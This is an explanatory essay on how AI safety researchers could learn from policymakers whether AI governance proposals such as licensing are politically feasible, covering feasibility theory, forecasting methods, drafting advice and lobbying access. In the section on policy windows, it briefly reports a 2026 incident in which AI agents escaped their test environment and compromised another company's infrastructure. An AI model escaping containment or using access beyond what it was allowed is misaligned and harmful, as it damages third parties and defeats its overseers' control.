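# Whether policymakers and AI safety researchers can establish an effective feedback loop on the political feasibility of governance proposals

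## What political feasibility and a feedback loop mean here

A researcher publishes a paper proposing that companies should need a government licence to train the most capable AI models. No legislator takes up the proposal, and the researcher never learns why.

A governance proposal is a suggested law, treaty, standard or institution for controlling how people develop or use AI. For example, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends "approval regulation", which would require developers to make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough to release, before they start developing it. This approach is modeled on drug approval and reactor licensing. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems, and access to the newest AI chips could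 depend on taking part. Many governance proposals come from AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it.

Policymakers are the legislators, ministers, officials and treaty negotiators who could adopt governance proposals. A researcher's paper seldom reaches them directly. Staffers, who work for a legislator or minister, are often the first to assess a proposal, and advocates, whose main work is persuading policymakers, often bring it to them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have their own views on licensing and their own access to policymakers.

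Researchers who want to know which of their proposals a government could adopt need a feedback loop with policymakers, a repeated cycle in which they present a proposal, learn how policymakers received it and why, revise it and present it again. Calls for closer work between analysts and policymakers predate AI policy. In *Public Policy Analysis*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Walker (1978) observed that few policy studies had led to new policies and partly blamed the way analysts carried them out. Walker wanted analysts and policymakers to do the work jointly, with a clear division of roles.

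### Political feasibility

Political feasibility is how likely a given set of decision-makers is to adopt a proposal and carry it out within a given period, if someone seriously tries to make that happen. It is a matter of degree, and it is defined only for specific decision-makers and a specific period.

Much of the reasoning behind a definition of this shape comes from the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith. A yes-or-no notion of feasibility rules out almost nothing in politics, as Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, points out. On that notion an outcome is feasible if some agent has an available action with any chance above zero of producing it. Only "hard constraints", such as the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, push the chance to zero. The more useful notion is a scale:

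SF(O) = P(O | maxA)

The scalar feasibility of an outcome is its probability given the best action an agent could take towards it. Economic, institutional and cultural facts are "soft constraints", which lower that probability without making the outcome impossible.

Under the condition about trying, an agent's own reluctance does not count against feasibility, because otherwise people could escape any obligation by declining to act on it. Other people's reluctance does count, so feasibility depends on who is pursuing the proposal. If a committee chair could schedule a licensing bill but dislikes it, that dislike does not make the bill less feasible for the chair, though it may be the biggest obstacle for an outside advocate. Researchers are nearly always in the advocate's position, so their estimates should include policymakers' unwillingness.

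*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that accounts of this kind assume an attempt, so they miss the obstacles that stop people from trying in the first place. This seems right as far as it goes. A bill might have decent prospects once a senator sponsors it but almost no prospect of finding a sponsor. Treating the senator's reluctance as a constraint on the outsider deals with most of the problem, but not with the case where no outsider has the staff or money to push at all. In that case, it helps to separate the chance that anyone tries from the chance of success if they do.

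Technical feasibility, by contrast, is whether people could carry out a proposal with available tools, regardless of the politics. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how countries could check each other's compliance with limits on AI, rates a mechanism "High" if there are no major technological hurdles, and "Medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. The ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11, which the report calls a very optimistic assumption, so "High" is not a forecast that a legislature will fund the mechanism. The ratings don't fully separate technical from political feasibility, though, because "Low" covers both very hard engineering and mechanisms that are "particularly politically intractable".

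Feasibility is also different from desirability. Lawford-Smith treats the two as independent inputs to a decision, along with risk, and thinks a very good outcome can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely. Suppose a licensing law has a one-in-twenty chance of being adopted and a reporting rule has a one-in-two chance. Leaving aside the risks of the attempt, licensing is still the better goal if it would do more than ten times as much good.

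Public popularity is the easiest of these to mistake for feasibility. Skodvin's *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy* (2007) ties feasibility to winning coalitions in the bodies that make the decision. The economists Buchanan and Tullock had argued in 1975 that a small group with a lot to lose can outweigh a large majority whose members each gain a little, which is why legislators often choose the direct regulation that industry prefers over pollution taxes. But having a lot to lose isn't enough either. When Norway taxed carbon dioxide, energy-intensive industry on the mainland won an exemption, while the offshore petroleum sector, which mattered far more to the economy, had to accept a rising burden through the 1990s. Skodvin argues that an interest group needs a tie to pivotal decision-makers, meaning those who can change the outcome of the vote. Licensing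 would put its costs on a few companies and spread its benefits across everyone else, so a favourable poll is evidence about only one part of its prospects.

### Policy windows and the Overton window

Political feasibility can change, sometimes quickly, and the standard explanation is the one the political scientist John Kingdon gave in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises his account as three largely independent streams: problems that people think government should address, proposals that experts have worked out, and political conditions such as elections, interest groups and public moods. When the streams meet, a policy window opens and adoption becomes much more likely for a short time. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that these windows are often fleeting. A crisis can open one, though not reliably. Birkland (1998) found that the effect of a shock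 depends on, among other things, how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Later work by Herweg and colleagues distinguishes an agenda window, when an issue gets attention and somebody attaches a proposal to it, from a decision window, when a coalition has to form and adopt something. Many issues get through the agenda window without any policy being adopted.

The Overton window is the range of proposals that politicians can publicly support at a given time without seriously hurting their electoral chances. Joseph Overton devised the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to show potential donors how an organisation that casts no votes could still influence policy. He ordered the options on an issue from least to most government involvement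 and marked the range that voters would tolerate. That range shifts mostly because public attitudes change, and politicians rarely move it themselves. The Center's example is drunk driving, which Americans treated leniently until Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, spent decades campaigning for tougher laws. The model is an incomplete guide to feasibility because it deals with the electoral risk of supporting a proposal, and a proposal that politicians can safely endorse can still fail in committee.

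Both windows have moved for AI safety within a few years. The British government hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the same series had become the Paris "AI Action Summit", where the US vice president, JD Vance, announced that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, uses this contrast to argue that researchers should, among other things, draft regulation that has no chance today so that it is ready when interest returns. Interest picked up in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, including a July breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. By 24 August, LawAI (2026) was co-hosting a policy discussion of these failures in Washington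 with a member of Congress as keynote speaker. These events show renewed attention and perhaps an agenda window. A refusal from early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about late 2026, so any record of what policymakers think of a proposal should include the date.

### Two communities, and what crosses between them

One explanation for the silence in the licensing case is cultural. Nathan Caplan proposed in 1979 that researchers and government officials form "two communities" with different languages and rewards. In his account, officials are practical people occupied with immediate problems, while researchers care about pure science and esoteric questions. Much survey evidence appears to support this. In one Canadian study, 833 officials rated how often they adopted academic research on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the average was 2.15.

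Newman, Cherney and Head (2015), in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, think the picture is too stark. They surveyed 2,084 Australian public servants between 2011 and 2013 and interviewed 126. About 61 per cent had written at least one document drawing on academic research in the past year, although the researchers still describe real users of research as a minority. They conclude that officials vary in how much they engage with research, and that the sharper division may be within government, between administrators and politicians, who have different incentives. The sample was not random and included no politicians, so the survey can't settle where the sharper division is. It also measured only whether research reaches officials, not whether their reactions reach researchers. An official who reads a paper, finds it unworkable and puts it aside may count as a user of research, even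 though the paper's writer never learns of the problem.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines what makes research usable, drawing on cases from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Information is salient when it bears on a choice somebody faces, at the time they face it; farmers need to know when the rain will come as well as how much. Credibility is the perception that the information meets scientific and technical standards, which people who can't check for themselves often judge by who took part. Legitimacy is the perception that the process was fair and took the relevant interests into account. All three are judgements by an audience, so the same paper can have them for one reader and lack them for another, and a serious shortfall in any of them can be enough to keep the work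 from being used. The parties to the biodiversity convention, for example, largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions they had little interest in.

Salience and credibility can conflict in a feedback loop. Involving decision-makers in research makes it more salient, but may make it less credible if outsiders suspect that politics distorted the science. An AI safety researcher who rewrites a proposal after talking to congressional staffers invites that suspicion.

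### The five steps of the loop

For the licensing proposal, a full turn of the loop would go like this.

1. Researchers make the proposal specific, preferably with someone who drafts legislation. They name the agency that would issue licences, the size of training run that would need one, and the penalty for going without. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* leaves "the exact hooks for a licensing regime" to future policymakers. That is a sensible place for a constitutional argument to stop, but it gives a staffer very little to disagree with.
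2. An advocate puts the draft to policymakers. Sometimes the researcher does it in person, or a knowledge broker does, meaning a person or body that carries questions and findings between researchers and government. A staffer is likely to read it first and may be the only one who does.
3. Policymakers react. The staffer asks which department would pay for the inspectors, an official doubts that the agency has the authority, a legislator declines to sponsor. Frontier developers are active at this step as well, so part of what the advocate hears may be a company's objection in a staffer's words.
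4. Whoever heard the reaction reports it to the people who designed the proposal. In practice this means the advocate or the broker, and nothing in their jobs need oblige them to do it.
5. The researchers revise, or decide on reflection that the objection is wrong, and the draft goes back to the same offices.

Companies can act at more than one step of the loop. Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé summarises, call the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote some problems over others, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research, all at the same time. Such a firm has something like its own feedback loop with government, probably a faster one than researchers have.

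Experts and officials do sometimes complete the feedback loop. Signé also describes a study by Valin and Huitema of European Union water policy, in which technical advisers went back and forth between what a solution required and what was politically feasible, adapting the solution as they went. Valin and Huitema call this "transcoding".

### Four tests of an effective loop

A feedback loop is effective if policymakers' reactions are informative and reach the people who design proposals before the decision is made, and if revisions keep the proposal's purpose.

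"Not politically feasible" is one of the least informative reactions a policymaker can give. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that people use the phrase loosely and confuse it with political cost, and asked analysts to identify the specific constraint behind each such verdict. Majone's main groups of constraints were limited political resources, the permissible distribution of costs and benefits, and the rules of the institutions involved. Each calls for a different fix. Compensation or a phase-in might help if the licensing bill fails because one industry bears all the cost, but not if a veto player, someone whose agreement the bill needs, objects to creating any new agency. Policymakers also need to see the whole proposal. Some policy entrepreneurs advance a reform in small steps so that decision-makers commit themselves before they see its full extent.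 Whatever the merits of this tactic, researchers learn little about the whole reform from the reaction to one harmless-looking step.

The opening case most plainly fails the test of whether feedback reaches the people who design proposals. An advocate may know exactly why three offices rejected the idea, but the next researcher to write about licensing may start from the same published paper, unaware of those reasons.

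Cash and colleagues note that information can come too early in the life of an issue, as well as too late. To be useful, feedback has to arrive before the final vote, while policymakers can still change the text. For a measure moving through a short policy window, that might leave a few weeks to complete the feedback loop once.

Keeping the purpose is the hardest test to apply, because every concession makes adoption more likely. A licence can be weakened to a registration requirement and then to a voluntary report, until the measure can no longer prevent what the researcher was worried about. The political scientist David Webber's definition of feasibility, which Skodvin quotes, allows for "a variety of modifications" to a proposal but still requires that the result solve or mitigate the problem. Researchers can hold themselves to this by writing down, before the first meeting, what the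 proposal has to achieve and which changes would defeat it. For example, a licensing regime has to be able to stop a dangerous training run, but which department issues the licence is negotiable.

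## How political feasibility is estimated

Political scientists have worked on how to estimate political feasibility since the late 1960s. *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (Dror, 1969) defines feasibility partly as a probability for each policy option, which depends on what the main actors want and can do, how they affect one another, public opinion, and the rules they work under. Majone's approach instead lists constraints, and treats a proposal as feasible if it satisfies every relevant one and infeasible otherwise. Researchers could use the probability to decide whether to carry on with a bill, and the list of constraints to decide what to change in it.

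### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose a two-step method. The analyst first rules out outcomes that hard constraints make impossible, then ranks the rest by how probable they are given the soft constraints.

If a treaty required every large data centre to install a monitoring chip by next spring, and no factory yet made that chip, the treaty would face a hard constraint, which lobbying could not remove. A Senate majority's dislike of new agencies is a soft constraint, because lobbying could change it. Nearly everything people call politically impossible is blocked by soft constraints.

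A proposal's feasibility depends heavily on the date by which it must take effect. Lawford-Smith distinguishes what an agent can do now from what it can become able to do. Someone who speaks no Portuguese, for example, can enrol in a class today and speak it later. A regulator with no inspectors can't enforce a licence this year, but it could in three years if Congress paid for inspectors. An estimate for the later date should therefore include the chance that Congress will pay for them.

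Critics have argued that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false, and constitutional limits are indeed hard to classify, since they bind a legislature today but a country can amend them. The dispute matters less for estimation than for philosophy, because an analyst who isn't sure that something is strictly impossible can give it a probability of 0.1 per cent.

### Mapping the actors

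In 1972, Arnold Meltsner set out a procedure for judging soft constraints. The analyst picks the policy issue and the place where it will be decided, such as a subcommittee, then lists everyone with a stake in the decision. The analyst records each one's motives, beliefs and resources, which include money, formal position, information and political skill. Finally, the analyst judges who will support the proposal, who will fight it, and which trades could produce a winning coalition.

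Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016, *Predicting Paris*) split the negotiations into 13 issues, such as the volume of climate finance, and placed the possible outcomes of each on a scale from 0 to 100. They used 185 submissions and statements, as well as interviews with negotiators, to place 16 countries and blocs, such as the small island states, on these scales. They also scored each party's influence, its flexibility, and how much it cared about each issue (its salience).

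The simplest way to turn such scores into a forecast is a weighted average:

expected outcome = Σ (influence × salience × position) / Σ (influence × salience)

Here is an invented example for the licensing bill, where 0 means no rules and 100 means a mandatory licence.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 20 | 60 | 90 | 5,400 |
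| Committee leaders | 60 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Consumer groups | 90 | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |

The forecast is about 43, which might correspond to a reporting rule. The committee leaders are the most influential actors, but they care little about the issue, so the developers pull the forecast towards their own position. If an accident raised the issue's salience to the leaders to 90, the forecast would rise to about 49 without anyone changing their mind about licensing.

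Sprinz and colleagues used two more elaborate models. In the Exchange Model, parties give way on issues they care less about in return for concessions elsewhere. In the Predictioneer's Game, some parties force others to shift their positions. The team published its predictions in October and November 2015 and later compared them with the agreed texts. The two models did not differ significantly in accuracy. Before the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, the Exchange Model had correctly identified two issues that would block a deal, including whether developing countries would have to make verifiable emission cuts. These predictions are some evidence of the models' accuracy, but they cover only two conferences.

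A map of this kind forecasts the terms of a deal but not a proposal's political feasibility. To estimate that as a probability, an analyst could rerun the calculation many times with different plausible scores and find the share of runs in which the result reaches the minimum the proposal needs.

The scores are the weak point because they rest largely on judgement and each party has to count as a single actor, even when it contains several factions. Four years into public negotiations, Brazil and China still had no clear position on the long-term emission goals. Most legislators have probably said even less about licensing AI models, so an actor map for the licensing bill would consist mainly of guesses until someone asked the legislators.

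### Counting veto players

A cruder method needs only the rules of the institution. The analyst lists every veto player, estimates the chance that each will agree if the earlier ones have, and multiplies these chances to get the chance of adoption. A federal licensing law in the United States would have to get past a committee in each chamber, a majority of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president. If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of adoption would be about 33 per cent.

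That figure treats the five decisions as independent. If one party controlled all five and its leaders decided together, the true chance could be close to 80 per cent. A count of veto players has the same flaw, and it also leaves out how strongly each one feels and whether any will find time for the bill. The count works better for comparing routes to the same goal. A rule that an agency can issue under its existing powers needs fewer agreements than a new statute, although a court may still strike the rule down.

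### Past cases and forecasts of passage

An analyst can estimate feasibility from how often similar proposals succeeded, instead of modelling the decision. The analyst chooses a class of past proposals, calculates the share that governments adopted, and adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new proposal. The estimate depends mostly on which class the analyst chooses. A proposal to license advanced AI models resembles proposals for drug approval and reactor licensing, as well as AI bills in Congress generally, and these classes could have very different adoption rates.

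Computer forecasts of bill passage automate this comparison. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2016) trained models on earlier Congresses, tested them on the next one, and repeated this from the 107th Congress to the 113th. He compared forecasts based on a bill's text with forecasts based on its context, such as whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party. He also compared forecasts that used only the information available when a bill was introduced with forecasts that used the latest information. Only the forecast made at introduction is a fair guide for a researcher still deciding what to propose, because later versions of a bill may include changes that legislators made to get it passed.

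The models in *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) forecast whether bills in American state legislatures will reach the full chamber, which is called floor action. They were well calibrated, in that about 30 per cent of the bills they gave a 30 per cent chance got floor action. In Pennsylvania's lower chamber, the best model gave an average probability above 90 per cent to bills that reached the floor. But reaching the floor is easier than becoming law, and some of the wording that best predicted floor action came from routine budget measures and commendations. Good calibration across thousands of mostly ordinary bills is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would forecast a contested bill of a new kind.

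In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on 99 AI bills with known outcomes, 38 adopted and 61 failed. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
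| Bill text, read by a language model | 0.80 |
| Bill text plus dated prior events | 0.89 |

A language model given the whole bill did worse than a rule that didn't use the bill's contents. The rule works because Congress passes a far smaller share of its AI bills than other legislatures do. But it gives every federal bill the same forecast, so researchers can't use it to compare the prospects of two federal drafts, which is usually what they want to do.

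The gain from prior events is uncertain because the test had so few bills that the difference between 0.86 and 0.89 comes to roughly two to four of them. Hindsight may also have raised the score. When Le and colleagues checked the events for 50 policies in their wider dataset, 229 came from analyses published after the bill's date, whose writers may have picked out events they already knew had mattered. A more complex setup with several AI agents scored 0.96, but the underlying models finished training after 64 per cent of the bills in the test, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. Le and colleagues do not treat any of these scores as a fully controlled test of forecasting.

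Le and colleagues also give a reason for caution about rehearsing a pitch on simulated policymakers instead of making a forecast. They replayed 121 proposals that AI agents had accepted from one another. Agents took the proposed action 5.8 per cent of the time without the proposal, 35.5 per cent with the partner's full persuasive pitch, and 40.5 per cent when the researchers merely listed the action as an available option. The arguments seem to have added nothing, so an advocate who tested three versions of an argument on such agents would learn very little about which one might persuade a senator.

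### Asking experts

Researchers can directly ask people who follow a negotiation closely to forecast its outcome. In September 2015, Sprinz and colleagues invited 104 climate experts to predict the Paris outcome on the same 13 scales. Of the 38 who responded, about a quarter were serving negotiators. The experts were told to enter the result they expected, even where they were advocating a different one. The group's combined prediction was significantly more accurate than individual experts' predictions. A researcher who relies on one well-connected contact to judge what is possible could therefore do better, with little extra effort, by asking ten people separately and averaging their answers.

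Groups of forecasters can also be surprised. In 2021, 111 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave a final forecast of a 20 per cent chance that the COP26 climate conference would finish the outstanding rules of the Paris Agreement. The conference finished them. One such surprise doesn't show bad calibration, since events given a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. Judging a group's forecasts of AI legislation would take dozens of questions with known outcomes.

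Dror proposed estimating feasibility with the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A Policy Delphi is a variant used to map disagreements rather than produce a consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one on European AI governance in mid-2024. They tested their questions at a roundtable in Brussels, then invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. In all, 29 people responded, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, including five policymakers in each round.

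In the first round, panellists rated statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for likelihood and once for desirability, and could explain each answer in writing. The second round covered priorities and specific policy options.

| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 9% | 48% |
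| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% |

Ojanen and colleagues describe a "desirability-probability gap", in which the policies experts most wanted, such as global governance and citizen participation, seemed among the least likely to happen. The published ratings show this gap for those policies, but they don't show that likelihood falls as desirability rises. Restrictions on large models had fewer supporters than global governance and also seemed less likely, with an average likelihood rating of about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for global governance.

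In the second round, 84 per cent of panellists rated enforcement resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities as important for keeping regulation up to date, the highest figure for any option. This is useful for anyone drafting a licence, because political feasibility covers carrying out a proposal as well as adopting it. Eighty per cent of panellists also rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. However, only two industry respondents took part in the first round and one in the second, so that result reflects the panel's makeup more than what the EU will do.

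Among recent methods built for AI governance, this survey comes closest to measuring political feasibility, because it asks how likely an outcome is. However, the panellists rated that likelihood without assuming that anyone would seriously pursue the outcome, so a proposal would score low just for being neglected. "Likely" also has no fixed numerical meaning. The second round did not ask the experts to revise their first answers, which is how Delphi panellists normally learn from one another. The panel expected governments to restrict large models on safety grounds, and Ojanen and colleagues point out that they did not, but nobody has scored the panel's ratings as a set.

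### Assumptions and text scores

Two other recent methods mostly don't estimate feasibility, although they sound as though they do. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives policymakers a way to identify a proposal's assumptions. The analyst asks why to govern, what to govern, who governs, and how, then compares the answers to find the assumptions. For instance, a proposal that gives auditing to outside firms assumes that competent firms exist and that developers will let them in.

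The CSET team applied this method to five American proposals, including OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk, California's SB 1047 and a framework from four US senators. Four of the five depended on government having enough technical talent, and four needed a working industry of outside auditors. All five relied on companies disclosing information about their development work. The proposals differed much more on which techniques reduce risk. Only SB 1047 assumed that developers can completely shut a model down.

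The method tests whether a proposal would work, which is closer to technical than political feasibility. Narayanan and colleagues mention political will as one thing officials need to do their jobs, but they don't estimate whether a legislature has it. They also leave out timing, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their steps. The verification ratings in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* have a similar gap, since they are based on the assumption that political will exists. Even so, exposing assumptions is good preparation for a meeting. A staffer who might otherwise call a bill unrealistic can instead be asked an answerable question, such as whether the agency could hire 50 evaluators.

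*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores the text of a policy on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has a weighted rubric. In the safety rubric, testing and evaluation counts for 25 per cent and whistleblower protection for 10 per cent. The team interviewed 24 experts to refine the rubrics and compiled 91 model policies. The software splits a document into overlapping 200-word passages, uses a language model to measure how close each passage is in meaning to each of 31 rubric items, and keeps the best match for each item.

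The scores describe a policy's subject matter, and Carvão and colleagues are clear that they measure relevance and alignment. They don't estimate the chance of adoption. The EU AI Act gets 61 out of 100 for safety and security and 53 for national security. But the categories overlap heavily, since the 20 policies that the team chose as models of safety policy scored slightly higher on average for national security than for safety. The tool also doesn't distinguish between provisions that promote something, restrict it or make an exception to it, so a bill that stopped states from requiring safety tests might score much like one that required them. Researchers could use the scores to spot which topics dropped out of a bill between drafts, but someone would then need to read the passages.

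### Usefulness against feasibility

To choose between proposals, researchers also need to estimate usefulness, meaning how much a proposal would reduce the risk if a government adopted it. More useful proposals are often less feasible. A strict rule might have outside auditors inspect AI companies every quarter and block any large training run that lacked strong evidence of safety. A lenient rule might let companies audit themselves and report whatever their own staff consider dangerous. Companies would fight the lenient rule less, but it would also prevent less harm.

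The trade-off between how useful a measure is and how easy it is to pass has exceptions. Companies already have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, so a security requirement may be both useful and fairly easy to pass. Clear evidence that a measure would prevent a disaster can also win over people who opposed it because of its cost.

Multiplying a proposal's usefulness by its feasibility gives its expected value as long as proposals don't affect each other, but in practice they may. A weak rule can use up the political will for a stronger one, because legislators feel that they have dealt with the issue. It can also make the stronger rule more feasible. Narayanan and colleagues note that investment in channels for sharing information between companies and government would make all five of their proposals easier to carry out. Which effect is larger will depend on the rule,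 and an analyst should at least guess which it is before concluding that the weaker rule is the better choice.

### What it is worth to learn a proposal's chance

Every method for estimating feasibility leaves a lot of uncertainty, so it helps to know when reducing that uncertainty is worth the effort. An invented example shows how to work this out.

Proposal B is worth 3 units if adopted and has a 30 per cent chance of adoption, so its expected value is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Proposal A is worth 10 units if adopted, but researchers are unsure how likely its adoption is. They think there is an 80 per cent probability that the chance is 2 per cent and a 20 per cent probability that it is 30 per cent. A's expected value is 10 × (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.76. If they can pursue only one proposal and have to choose now, they should choose B.

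Now suppose they can first learn A's true chance from policymakers.

| What they learn | Probability | Value of A | Value of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance is 2% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | B |
| A's chance is 30% | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 | A |

With feedback, the plan's expected value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.32. Without feedback it was 0.9, so feedback raises it by 0.42, or almost half. In four cases out of five, the researchers would learn that A is not a serious prospect and go back to B, no better off. The gain comes entirely from the fifth case, where A is a serious prospect that they would otherwise have dropped.

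The example assumes that the feedback is free and always correct, and that it arrives before the researchers commit to a proposal. It also assumes that the researchers know what each proposal is worth and how likely B is to succeed, that a failed attempt does no harm, and that asking policymakers about A doesn't change its prospects. The example leaves out revision, and the feedback would be worth more if policymakers also explained what was wrong with A and the researchers could fix it.

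Feedback has value here only because it could change the researchers' decision. If A's chance in the better case were 8 per cent instead of 30, A would be worth at most 0.8, and the researchers would choose B whatever they heard.

The feedback is worth much less if policymakers are sometimes wrong. Suppose they report whether A is a serious prospect and are correct 80 per cent of the time in either case. A favourable report then raises the probability that A's chance is 30 per cent from one in five to one in two. That still makes A the better choice, but the value of the feedback falls from 0.42 to about 0.22. If policymakers are correct less than about 57 per cent of the time, even a favourable report doesn't justify switching to A, and the researchers gain nothing by asking.

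## Who can ask policymakers, and whether researchers hear the answer

Many proposals are too vague for policymakers to accept or reject, so they get no useful reaction. Others never reach a meeting with policymakers. When an advocate does present a proposal, they may not tell researchers how policymakers responded.

### Something definite to react to

Staffers can give researchers more useful feedback on a specific proposal than on a vague one. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress from 2023 until its money ran out in 2025. He contrasts the suggestion that the government should keep track of advanced AI chips with a proposal that the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse yearly reports on the location of every chip of two named models. A staffer can do little with the first. Even if every detail of the second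 is wrong, a staffer can reply that three people are too few, or that the job belongs in another department, and a researcher can use either answer.

In 2025, Green-Lowe listed eleven AI policies that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out fully enough to put to a decision-maker. One was a 2020 proposal that AI companies commit in advance to sharing any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. Its designers had suggested brackets, like those of an income tax, but nobody had written the clause that a company would add to its charter. The Center itself liked the idea of making developers carry insurance, but never settled how much they should carry. The list is one person's, and Green-Lowe asked readers to correct it, so it is better evidence that a backlog exists than of how long it is.

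The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) was a draft bill that attempted to detail a whole regulatory system, covering permits for AI development, hardware monitoring, civil liability, emergency powers and a new government office. One of the questions Green-Lowe's team heard most often was which cabinet department should run that office. To answer it, they studied the structure of the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. They also talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within Commerce, and learned that it was not a regulator and had no interest in hosting one. Green-Lowe points out that a literature review wouldn't have revealed this. The team concluded that Commerce would have to create a new office.

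In December 2024, five senators led by Mitt Romney proposed exactly that, an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Policy welcomed the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. The match doesn't show that the senators took the idea from the Center, because anyone who asked NIST the same question could have reached the same conclusion.

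Still, the Center for AI Policy had completed the feedback loop on one point. The same few people wrote the bill, took it to policymakers and changed it, so nobody had to pass the objection on. They revised the bill again after the 2024 election. Green-Lowe describes the second edition, released in April 2025, as friendlier to Republicans because it relied more on private auditors and less on a bureaucracy. A small government office could block a model's release if an audit didn't satisfy it, so the revision seems to have kept the bill's purpose, at least for releasing models, though perhaps not for training them.

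A drawback of drafting is that every detail gives someone a new reason to say no. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, uses carbon pricing as an example. People who agree that emissions should cost money can still disagree about whether to use a tax or tradable permits, what to exempt, and how to spend the revenue. García Martínez advises advocates to tell policymakers which parts of a policy are essential and which are open to change. Otherwise a researcher might hear that an office disliked the licensing bill when it only disliked the choice of department.

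A proposal doesn't always need to be a full bill, because Congress has its own lawyers who can turn a detailed white paper into legal text. Green-Lowe's example of a good white paper is the Federation of American Scientists' plan for an AI early warning system, which gives a budget, a staffing estimate and a home for the new office, and describes who would do what.

### How little time there is

Even a good draft has to compete for a staffer's attention. Green-Lowe offers a rough calculation for Congress. Suppose a staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics, each with 25 live proposals:

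3,000 / (6 × 20 × 25) = 1 hour per proposal per year

Green-Lowe thinks interruptions reduce that to 20 or 30 minutes. He made up the inputs to illustrate the problem, and no staffer divides time so evenly. A proposal that a committee is about to vote on will get days, and most others will get no time. Whether anyone gives the staffer a reason to look at a proposal therefore matters more than the average.

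British offices are small too. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that members of Parliament (MPs) typically have three to five staffers, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. Few of the staffers García Martínez met knew much about AI, and they often said they had no time to learn. This is an advocate's impression of the offices that agreed to talk, and those offices may well know more about AI than the average office does.

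### Who gets the meetings

Companies get far more of policymakers' time than anyone else who works on AI, as far as the published records show. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten with Google, while civil society groups had 12 and academics had one.

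The British figures come from an evaluation of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent anyone from developing superintelligent AI. The forum user lgonza and a co-author reviewed ministers' published meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 about AI, including 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. There, industry had 8.7 meetings for every one that anyone else had. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

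Both counts come from people who want less corporate influence over AI policy, or more money for those opposing it. The direction is probably right, because the gaps are so wide. But neither count includes informal contact, and the Commission figures leave out junior officials, who do much of the drafting. Meeting counts also don't measure what anyone learned. Some of the 530 meetings may have had nothing to do with regulation, since ministers also meet companies about investment and government contracts.

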